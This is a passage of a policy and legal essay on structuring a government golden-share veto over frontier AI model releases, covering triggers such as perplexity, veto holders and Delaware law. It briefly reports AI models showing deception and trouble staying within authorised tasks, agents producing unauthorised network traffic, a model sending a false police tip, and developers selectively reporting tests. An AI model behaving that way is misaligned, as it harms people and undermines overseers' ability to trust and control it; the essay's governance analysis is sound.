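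A drafter can extend a veto to some omissions by making a safety step a condition of an act. For example, the charter could forbid the company to begin a hacking test until an independent engineer has confirmed that the test system is isolated. Running the test without that confirmation would then be a breach. But each such condition restricts how the company works, and a long enough list would amount to a safety code that the government enforced through a single share. The trade item in the U.S. Steel charter similarly turned a veto into a duty to follow recommendations. Such conditions are safest when they are few and the charter states them in full.

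### Choosing a trigger

The drafter must also decide which models the veto covers. A trigger determines which models the developer has to notify the government about, and a risk threshold determines when the government may block one. The trigger can be fairly crude, because a developer whose harmless model crosses it only has to file a notice and perhaps wait a few days, whereas a crude risk threshold would let the government block harmless models.

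OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI may say.

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can count the operations in a training run and estimate them beforehand. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, often far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier. A charter with the same threshold would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

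Ball gives two reasons why compute thresholds fail. Algorithms improve quickly, so the same amount of computing produces a stronger model each year, and thresholds designed before 2024 failed to capture reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining. He also worries that a fixed threshold eventually catches small firms, but this matters less here because a charter binds only one company.

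Test results in named risk areas measure potential harm more directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of biological-weapons test in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. But such tests are useful only if they are well designed, and they cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected.

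A veto triggered by general capability might cover a model whose dangers nobody has anticipated. But a single benchmark is a poor trigger because models eventually reach its ceiling. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93 percent. A trigger at 95 percent would therefore never apply, and one at 85 percent would no longer separate the best models from ordinary ones.

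The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method estimates both test difficulty and model ability, so Epoch can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. Anthropic maintains its own version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the web notes *Epoch AI*. A charter would therefore need to specify who calculates the score and what threshold applies.

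### The perplexity debate

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a simpler yardstick. On November 22 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and one that gave each one nine-tenths would score about 0.11.

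Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expected further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reached 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ." Constantin points out that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations. They were proposing commitments among developers, not a government veto, though a charter could use the same number.

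Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as the size of the training run. It can also fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's models would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's range at the older rate, but under seven weeks at the newer one. A government that reviewed its threshold yearly would be far too slow. The numbers are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured them on a small sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden bend in the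 trend was a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but listed three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes them.

His first objection was that the measure misses progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) makes the same point in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* by comparing GPT-4o with o3. OpenAI's chart, as Mowshowitz reads it, is equally strong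 evidence against the measure, because pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more useful.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, and some changes to training could make it unclear what counts as gaming.

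Kaplan's remaining concern was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models drift from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides perplexity, Kaplan would measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

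Anthropic had a commercial reason to resist a simple version of OpenAI's proposal. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit. (Measuring per character would remove that distortion.) But Kaplan's main examples come from OpenAI's own models, and they are convincing whatever his motives. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the same criticisms but still favour a perplexity limit as part of a wider system, with outside auditors and room to amend it.

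The charter for a safety veto should cover a model that meets any one of several triggers. A developer that made its model's perplexity look worse would then still have to report the model if it scored highly on the capability index or did well on a weapons test. Perplexity should not be part of the risk threshold, however, because it doesn't indicate what harm a model might do. A refusal based on it would be a refusal based on how capable the model is.

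### An illustrative clause

The wording below illustrates how these choices could fit together, and no company has adopted it. Its deadline falls between the two that Belgium used.

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | The Company shall notify the Holder before it (a) publishes the weights of a Covered Model; (b) gives anyone outside the Company access to one, except testers under contract; or (c) uses one internally for more than 30 days, or for any period with unsupervised access to outside computer systems. |
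| Trigger | A model is a Covered Model if it passes the published level for perplexity or for general capability, or reaches the warning level on a published test for a Named Harm. An updated version counts as a new model if it improves on the last notified version by more than the published margin. |
| Risk threshold | The Holder may object only if the evidence shows that the decision, with the Company's safeguards in place, would create a substantial risk of a Named Harm that no lesser safeguard would remove. The Named Harms are (i) serious help to non-specialists in making biological or chemical weapons; (ii) serious help in disabling power, water or hospital systems; and (iii) seriously harmful action by the model, outside its authorised task, that the Company could not promptly stop. |
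| Deadline | The Holder has ten working days from receiving the notice and test results to object, with written reasons. The Company shall wait for that period before it publishes weights, and before any other listed decision if the model has reached a warning level. Otherwise it may proceed after giving notice, but shall reverse the decision if the Holder objects in time. |
| Default outcome | If the Holder does not object in time, the Company may proceed. An objection ends after 90 days unless the Holder renews it with new reasons. The Company may resubmit at any time with stronger safeguards. |
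| Exclusions | The Holder may not require the Company to train, release, sell or keep offering a model. It may not object because of a model's political content, its price, its effect on jobs or the Company's choice of customers. |

The waiting rule is slightly stricter than the one drawn from the EU cases, which would make a developer wait only before an irreversible release. A developer can switch off a hosted model after an objection, but by then a user may already have learned from it how to culture a pathogen.

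### A model that fails a biological-weapons test

Suppose 5 of 50 novices complete a simulated attack without the model, while 20 of another 50 complete it with the model's help. The result exceeds the warning level, so the developer has to wait. The developer then adds filters that block questions about pathogens and repeats the test with new volunteers, and only 6 of 50 succeed.

Under the clause, the government could still block publication of the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters, and the relevant result would then be 20 out of 50. The government would have much more trouble blocking a hosted release, where the filters stay in place and the difference between 5 and 6 could easily be chance. The same model can therefore pass for one kind of release and fail for another. A charter that reserved "release" as a single decision would obscure this.

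The numbers make this case clear, but if 9 novices had succeeded with the filters on, the government and the developer could each have cited the result as support. The published tests should therefore state in advance how many people must take part and how large an increase counts as substantial.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A real release decision is harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed greater deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

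A clause that named only weapons and attacks on infrastructure would have allowed this model's release. The third Named Harm might have covered it, but deception in a test is not yet seriously harmful action, and the government would have had to show that the behaviour was likely to cause serious damage that OpenAI could not promptly stop. It is unclear from the public reports whether it could have shown this. OpenAI applied a stricter standard than a narrow veto could, as a company is entitled to do with its own product.

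OpenAI chose to shelve the model, so there was nothing for a veto to block. A veto would have mattered if executives had decided to go ahead despite the test results. If the company had kept the model for its own staff, the internal-use rule would have applied after 30 days.

The case also exposes a flaw in the illustrative trigger. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Retraining a shelved model to behave better may not make it more capable, so the new version could fall below the margin for notice even though the government would want to check its safety. The clause could require notice of any replacement for a model that the company withheld on safety grounds. That would give companies a reason to call a safety problem a commercial delay, but an extra ten-day review is a small enough burden that most would probably be honest.

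### A stronger model kept for internal use

Suppose a developer finishes a model much more capable than anything it sells and gives it to its own researchers, as Anthropic may have done with its November model. The model passes the general capability level, so the company must notify the government if it uses the model for more than 30 days or lets it act unsupervised on outside systems. The 30-day period is arbitrary, but the clause needs some limit, because a company could call any internal use a test if testing were exempt indefinitely. With no exemption at all, the government would have a say in every experiment.

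The clause would have applied to a company that gave a Covered Model open internet access in its own tests, as the UK institute did. It would not have helped with Anthropic's misconfigured systems, because Anthropic believed the models had no access.

Even after notice, the government might have no ground to object. The model may have shown no dangerous behaviour, and the main worry may be that it will speed up the development of its successors, which is not a Named Harm. Kaplan wants developers to measure this acceleration, and a drafter could use his measure to define a fourth Named Harm. But speeding up research is much of what a frontier developer does with its models, so a veto on that ground would cover most of the company's work. A duty to report the acceleration would be easier to defend than a power to stop it, at least until someone can identify when it becomes dangerous.

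### A refusal to sell to the military

Military use has already caused a dispute between the US government and an AI developer. If a company declined to sell a model to the armed forces and an official argued that the refusal endangered the country, the clause would not allow the official to use the veto. The company would not have proposed a listed act, the harm is not on the list, and the exclusions rule out an order to sell.

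The answer might change if the charter also required government consent for changes to the safety policy. If a company added a ban on military use to its policy, the government could argue that the ban weakened national security. If the grounds for refusing consent were open-ended, the government could then block the change and force the company to keep its old terms. This is another reason to leave the safety policy off the list of decisions subject to the veto.

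Other people would use a veto for the opposite purpose. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls for institutional vetoes that would stop AI research from reaching armed forces. It also calls for "predefined thresholds" and appeals, but one of its example thresholds is credible military integration. Both sides could call their version a safety veto, so a charter that left "safety" undefined would let whoever held the share decide what it meant.

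An official could still put pressure on the company by objecting to its next release. The official would have to cite one of the Named Harms in the written reasons, which would make a pretext harder to sustain. But a capable model will often produce at least one worrying test result that the official could use.

### How tight the list should be

Developers can evade a tight definition. If the charter covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer can stay under the threshold by training more efficiently. If it covers only public release, the company can use its best model internally or offer it to a few chosen customers. Rolls-Royce's rule against splitting up a sale would be harder to apply here, because a judge would have to decide whether a series of model updates counts as avoidance.

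A broadly defined veto could be used for political ends. A power to block anything that "threatens safety" would cover any attempt by a developer to evade it, but it would also cover a chatbot's answers about an election if an official was willing to call them dangerous. To limit this risk, the illustrative clause defines the acts subject to veto fairly broadly and the grounds for refusal narrowly. A developer then has few ways to keep a dangerous model outside the veto, while the government needs evidence of a specific harm to refuse.

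Broad coverage exposes developers to political pressure even when the grounds for a veto are narrow, because every notice gives officials a chance to bargain for favours. A developer that had to notify weekly updates would send about 50 notices a year. If each review took ten working days, about two updates would be under review at any time, so officials would almost always have that chance. The margin for updates therefore limits political pressure as much as the list of harms does. If the margin is too wide, though, a developer could turn a modest model into a dangerous one through a series of small changes. The clause prevents this by measuring each version against the last one the company notified, so small changes add up until they cross the margin.

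## Choosing who holds the veto and what evidence they need

The illustrative clause gives the veto to "the Holder" without saying who that is. Whoever holds it has to judge whether a risk is substantial and whether a lesser safeguard would remove it, and their judgment will depend on what they know about the model and who can fire them. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled out one popular choice, a federal commission whose members the president cannot dismiss at will.

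### Six possible holders

| Holder | Expertise | Speed | Independence from the president | Accountability | Who can dismiss the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president | Depends on advisers | Hours | None | To voters | Congress, by impeachment |
| A department | Can hire specialists | Days | Very little | To the president and Congress | The president, at will |
| A multi-member commission | Members can specialise | Days or weeks, since members must meet and vote | Some, from fixed terms and public votes | To the president, Congress and the courts | The president, at will |
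| A technical body inside a department | High | As fast as its tests allow | Very little | Through the department | Superiors in the department |
| A court | Depends on witnesses | Days for a temporary order, often years for a final one | High | Written reasons and appeals | Congress, by impeachment |
| A private trust | Depends on the trustees | Days | High | Weak | Whoever the trust's terms name |

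A president can decide within hours, and voters know whom to blame. But presidents have little time to study test results, and they might want many other things from an AI developer. The U.S. Steel charter names Donald Trump personally, and a safety charter should at least name an office rather than a person.

A department can employ specialists and keep a record of each decision. But the president can fire its secretary at will, and the department may have other business with the same developer. The Defense Department, for example, buys AI models, so it could delay a release to get better terms on its purchases.

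The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, would probably understand the evidence best. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, so its director could not easily resist a secretary like the one who telephoned U.S. Steel about Granite City. CAISI's access to unreleased models has also rested on voluntary agreements, and a developer that now shares worrying results might withhold them if CAISI could block a release.

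Federal judges are the hardest veto holders to intimidate because they serve for life unless Congress removes them. But a judge cannot act until someone brings a case, so a government lawyer would first have to find out about the danger. The developer could go ahead unless the government persuaded the judge, so the burden of proof would fall on the government, as it should under a narrow veto. The judge would have to decide which side's experts to believe, perhaps over a weekend.

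### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of an independent commission

A commission used to look like a good compromise between these. Congress could give several experts long terms and forbid the president to fire them without a good reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, was designed this way. Its five members serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

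In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of these things. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

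Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. He counted the FTC's binding rules, its own enforcement proceedings and its lawsuits against companies as exercises of executive power. An agency that carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises that power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." A federal commission that could stop a company from releasing a model would almost certainly exercise executive power too, as would the commission in the Sanders bill.

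A government lawyer might answer that a golden share is property, and that voting a share is different from enforcing a law. Britain made a similar argument about its share in the airports company BAA and lost, though that case was decided under EU law. The argument is untested in the United States and would be hard to win there, because an official who decides for the government whether a company may sell its product looks very much like a member of the executive branch.

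Adding the old removal protection to a new statute anyway would achieve little. The opinion notes that in earlier cases the court struck out that protection and left the rest of the agency in place, so the commission would probably survive but the president could fire its members.

Such a commission would still offer some protection against political control. Its members would have to meet and vote, dissenters could publish their reasons, and a president who wanted a different result would have to fire members publicly. But Trump did that at the FTC, where he fired the members most likely to dissent.

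Roberts, writing for the majority, also argued for a single accountable official. He said that independent agencies are insulated from the president but still subject to politics, because they become more responsive to Congress. When one elected person is responsible, the public knows "whom to blame—and whom to fire." This argument is fair for broad policy but less convincing for a veto over individual releases, since few voters will choose a president because of one delayed model, and a second-term president cannot run again.

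The ruling left some room for independence:

- **Bodies that only investigate and inform.** Congress can still create agencies to help with its own work, as long as they exercise no executive power.
- **The Federal Reserve.** On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted 5–4 to keep an injunction that stops Trump from removing a Fed governor while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia. The Fed's special position comes from its resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States. An AI commission has no ancestor of that kind.
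- **Specialised courts.** The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect judges on bodies such as the Tax Court. A specialised AI court might therefore be possible, but its designers would be relying on a question that the justices deliberately left for later.

The ruling may also affect the staff who do the testing. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and that the majority mentioned no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. If those protections weakened, an evaluator at CAISI who reported an unwelcome result could be fired, not just reassigned.

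### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A president cannot dismiss private trustees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed example of private trustees with authority over a frontier developer. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Four were filled when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

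The trust holds a single Class T share that, like a golden share, has no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no other vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trust therefore chooses most of the people who supervise the company but, unlike the holder of a golden share, has no veto over what the company does.

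The founders hold another single share, Class F, through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. Unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date, the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the jointly owned company for 90 days.

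The board can also check the trust. One of the trust's four directors occupies a designated seat. If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

A trust entitled to choose a majority of directors can also lose that majority by failing to fill a vacant seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left only three of six directors chosen by the trust, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

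To stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, the trustees would have to find out about the planned release, persuade their directors to stop it or appoint others who would, and wait for the board to instruct the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but according to the filing it could do so only by this indirect route. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on such a release.

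The trust has one right that a safety veto could include. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain acts, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who learn of a decision in advance have at least some chance to use their power over the board.

The rules for changing the trust are harder to establish. Its legal designers wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that, as a safeguard, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees, and that the required majority would rise over time. Fortune (June 2026) described a paper that treated this override as a kill switch for investors. But loops found no such override in the charter, which let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's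 consent. He concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Stokel-Walker reports that under the structure adopted for the listing, changes need substantial agreement from several parties.

If a supermajority can still end the trust, and the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards that vote, the founders could stop outside investors from ending the trust but could not end it alone. The trust would be in a fairly strong position as long as the founders supported it, but a weaker one if the trustees had to overrule both the founders and the investors.

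The trustees also choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit. This protects them from presidents and impatient shareholders, but it also prevents the public from replacing trustees who are too lenient. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." A trust that held a public veto would need someone outside the company to appoint at least some of its trustees.

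### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has something much closer to a safety veto. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority over safety procedures. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

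An internal advisory group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's power therefore works like a later objection to that decision. Its grounds for objecting are also looser than those in the illustrative clause. It need not show that the model would cause a named harm, a freedom that suits a private body better than a government.

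The committee's independence is uncertain. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which led Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, to remark that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

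Making a state attorney general a party to the agreement gives someone outside OpenAI a reason to defend the committee's powers. But the parties can renegotiate the agreement. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it should its structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee appears to have publicly blocked a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but public reports attribute the decision to the company's own standards and mention no order from the committee. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on AI developer governance by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), calls a stop power "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

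That may be a little harsh on a committee that works quietly. Managers who expect an objection may fix a model before anyone objects, and outsiders would see nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues allow for this. They would accept a rehearsal under independent observation, and they think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. OpenAI and Anthropic could both publish that number without disclosing anything about their models.

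### What the company knows and the holder does not

Every holder in the table would depend on the developer for most of its information, and a developer can mislead a veto holder without falsifying anything. In the illustrative case's biological-weapons test, 6 of 50 novices succeeded with the filters on. If the true success rate were 20 percent, a test of 50 novices would show 10 successes on average, but about 10 percent of tests would show 6 or fewer. A company that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest result would have about a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.90⁵) of reporting a score that low. The holder could check every figure in the report and still underestimate the risk, because it would not see the other four tests.

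The company may also misread its own evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even an honest report to a veto holder in June would not have explained why the traffic mattered.

An outside evaluator with access to internal data can do better. In its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration. A veto holder who relied on the August report would have thought it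 had more time than it did.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since others could copy the methods a company uses to speed up its research. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and a reader of the redacted version can't tell whether that happened here.

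A veto holder should therefore see the full evidence, not just the published version, under a duty of confidentiality. A judge who hears an appeal would need the full evidence too. The public should get a summary and a stated reason for each redaction. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for records of important decisions, which would let a company keep a record's contents secret for a stated period but never hide that the record exists.

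METR could see a great deal and stop nothing, while a government veto holder might be in the opposite position. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These promises would help a veto holder, but a company that made them voluntarily can withdraw them. A charter could turn them into a right by requiring the developer to supply:

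- the model itself, with and without its safeguards
- the results of every run of the published tests, including abandoned ones
- a record of incidents during training and testing
- any written objection from staff who worked on the model

The period for objecting should start only when the holder has all of this evidence. Belgium has a similar rule for its pipeline company. The holder should also be limited to perhaps one follow-up request, because otherwise officials could postpone the deadline indefinitely by asking for more files.

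### The auditors under the White House accord

The government has begun to arrange another source of information. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to form internal safety teams, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

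The companies are thus supposed to hire their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the minimum standards. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that existed before the year began. An AI auditor who starts without such rules will probably have to negotiate the scope of the work with the company that pays for it, and a company choosing between two auditors has an obvious reason to prefer the less demanding one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count an auditor paid by the company as independent.

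An audit of a developer's internal controls would be most useful for showing whether the veto holder can trust the test results that come with a notice. It is not enough to decide whether to use the veto, because the next model could be dangerous even if an auditor confirms that the developer follows its testing procedure, keeps proper records and has enough people on its safety team.

The accord may not stay voluntary. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe it as self-regulation outside formal government monitoring. But after Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House announced that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional." Officials who want information badly enough will apparently demand it whether or not the agreement allows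 it. A written list of what the holder may see would inform the government and protect the developer from wider demands.

### Separating the facts from the decision

A drafter could split the work between an examiner with technical skill, who finds the facts, and an accountable official, who decides what to do about them. Belgium's pipeline rules had a similar split, but it did little to keep politics out because the minister appointed the representatives who reported to him. How much a split achieves depends on who controls the examiner and whether the examiner's findings bind the official.

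Suppose an official wants to delay a developer whose chatbot has embarrassed the president, but the examiner finds no danger in the developer's new model. If the examiner only gives advice, the official can object anyway, though a court would have the examiner's report as evidence of pretext. If the charter allows an objection only after the examiner certifies a Named Harm, the official cannot use the veto.

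Suppose the examiner finds a danger, but the developer is a friend of the administration. Requiring a certificate doesn't help here, because the official can let the deadline pass, and silence counts as permission. To deal with favouritism, the charter would have to make the certificate itself stop the release unless the official lifted the block in writing and under their own name. The friend might still get permission, but the public would know who gave it and what the examiner had found.

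The Slaughter ruling makes it harder to put the examiner inside the government. A federal body that only investigates and reports to Congress may keep its protection from dismissal, but an official could ignore its reports. If its certificate controlled the veto, the body would probably be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its members. If the executive branch housed both the veto holder and an examiner with a binding certificate, political pressure would therefore mostly shift from the veto decision to the threat of firing the examiner.

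The charter that creates a golden share could instead name a private examiner, such as a trust or a testing organisation, and let the government object only with a certificate from that examiner. This limit would be part of the share, as the 15 percent threshold was part of the British shares. The president could replace the official who used the veto but not the examiner. No court appears to have ruled on a clause like this, and a future administration might argue that the government cannot hand its judgement about public safety to a private body. But the government would be accepting a share with limited rights, which is easier to defend than a statute that forbids the president to fire an official.

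Political influence would then move to the choice of examiner. That is an improvement, because the examiner is chosen before anyone knows which model will be in dispute, which makes the choice less useful for influencing a particular decision. To make the choice harder to control, the charter could start with a list of nine candidates and let the government and the developer strike four each. The remaining candidate would serve a single fixed term for a fee set in advance. However, few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or may hope to, so the examiner could end up closer to the industry than to the government.

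Splitting the work also takes time. Under the ten-day deadline, the examiner might have seven working days and the official three. Seven days is too short for a new trial with 100 volunteers, so the examiner would need access to the model while the developer was still testing it.

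## Creating the share in law and enforcing it

Delaware law already allows a golden share whose rights depend on a private examiner's certificate. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a corporation issue a class of stock with whatever special rights its charter states. Those rights can depend on outside facts if the charter clearly explains how the facts affect them. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Section 151, Delaware Code* (1994) defined such facts to include "a determination or action by any person or body," which would cover an examiner's certificate.

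It is harder to get a developer to issue the share, to find federal authority to hold it, and to block a model before its release.

### Voluntary issue in Delaware

A developer would create a class of preferred stock containing a single share. This normally requires a charter amendment, which the board proposes and the shareholders approve by a majority of all the votes. The board can skip the shareholder vote if the charter already authorizes "blank-check" preferred stock, which the board can issue on terms it chooses. The developer then files the terms with the state and sells the share to the government for a token price.

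At Anthropic, the board would have to propose the amendment, and the founders' votes would be enough to approve it. Ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, according to the company's filing, which Lichtenberg quotes.

*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines a private golden share that a few American companies with a social mission have given to a foundation. The share pays nothing but can block a sale of the company or a change to its mission. Thomas concludes that these vetoes look lawful in Delaware, although no court has tested the model as a whole. The nearest case law concerns lenders who used golden shares to stop borrowers from filing for bankruptcy. Federal courts struck down some of those vetoes because public policy protects access to bankruptcy. No similar policy protects a right to sell a company or amend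 its charter, so a safety veto should be enforceable if it doesn't block bankruptcy filings.

But a veto over model releases goes further than the vetoes Thomas studied. He points out that whether a company succeeds in its mission depends largely on day-to-day business decisions, which the foundation cannot block. Delaware law leaves those decisions to the board unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, so the veto belongs in the charter, not a side contract. In 2024 a Delaware trial judge struck down a contract that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for a long list of decisions, but noted that the bank could have put most of those rights in its charter. The legislature then changed the law to allow such contracts, but a charter provision is still safer because it is public and binds the company directly.

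Thomas also asks whether the holder of a golden share would owe duties to the other shareholders. Delaware courts impose such duties on a controlling stockholder, meaning one with most of the votes or effective control of the board. A holder that can only block a few decisions has neither. The government could probably rely on the same reasoning, but its argument would weaken with each decision it gained the power to block.

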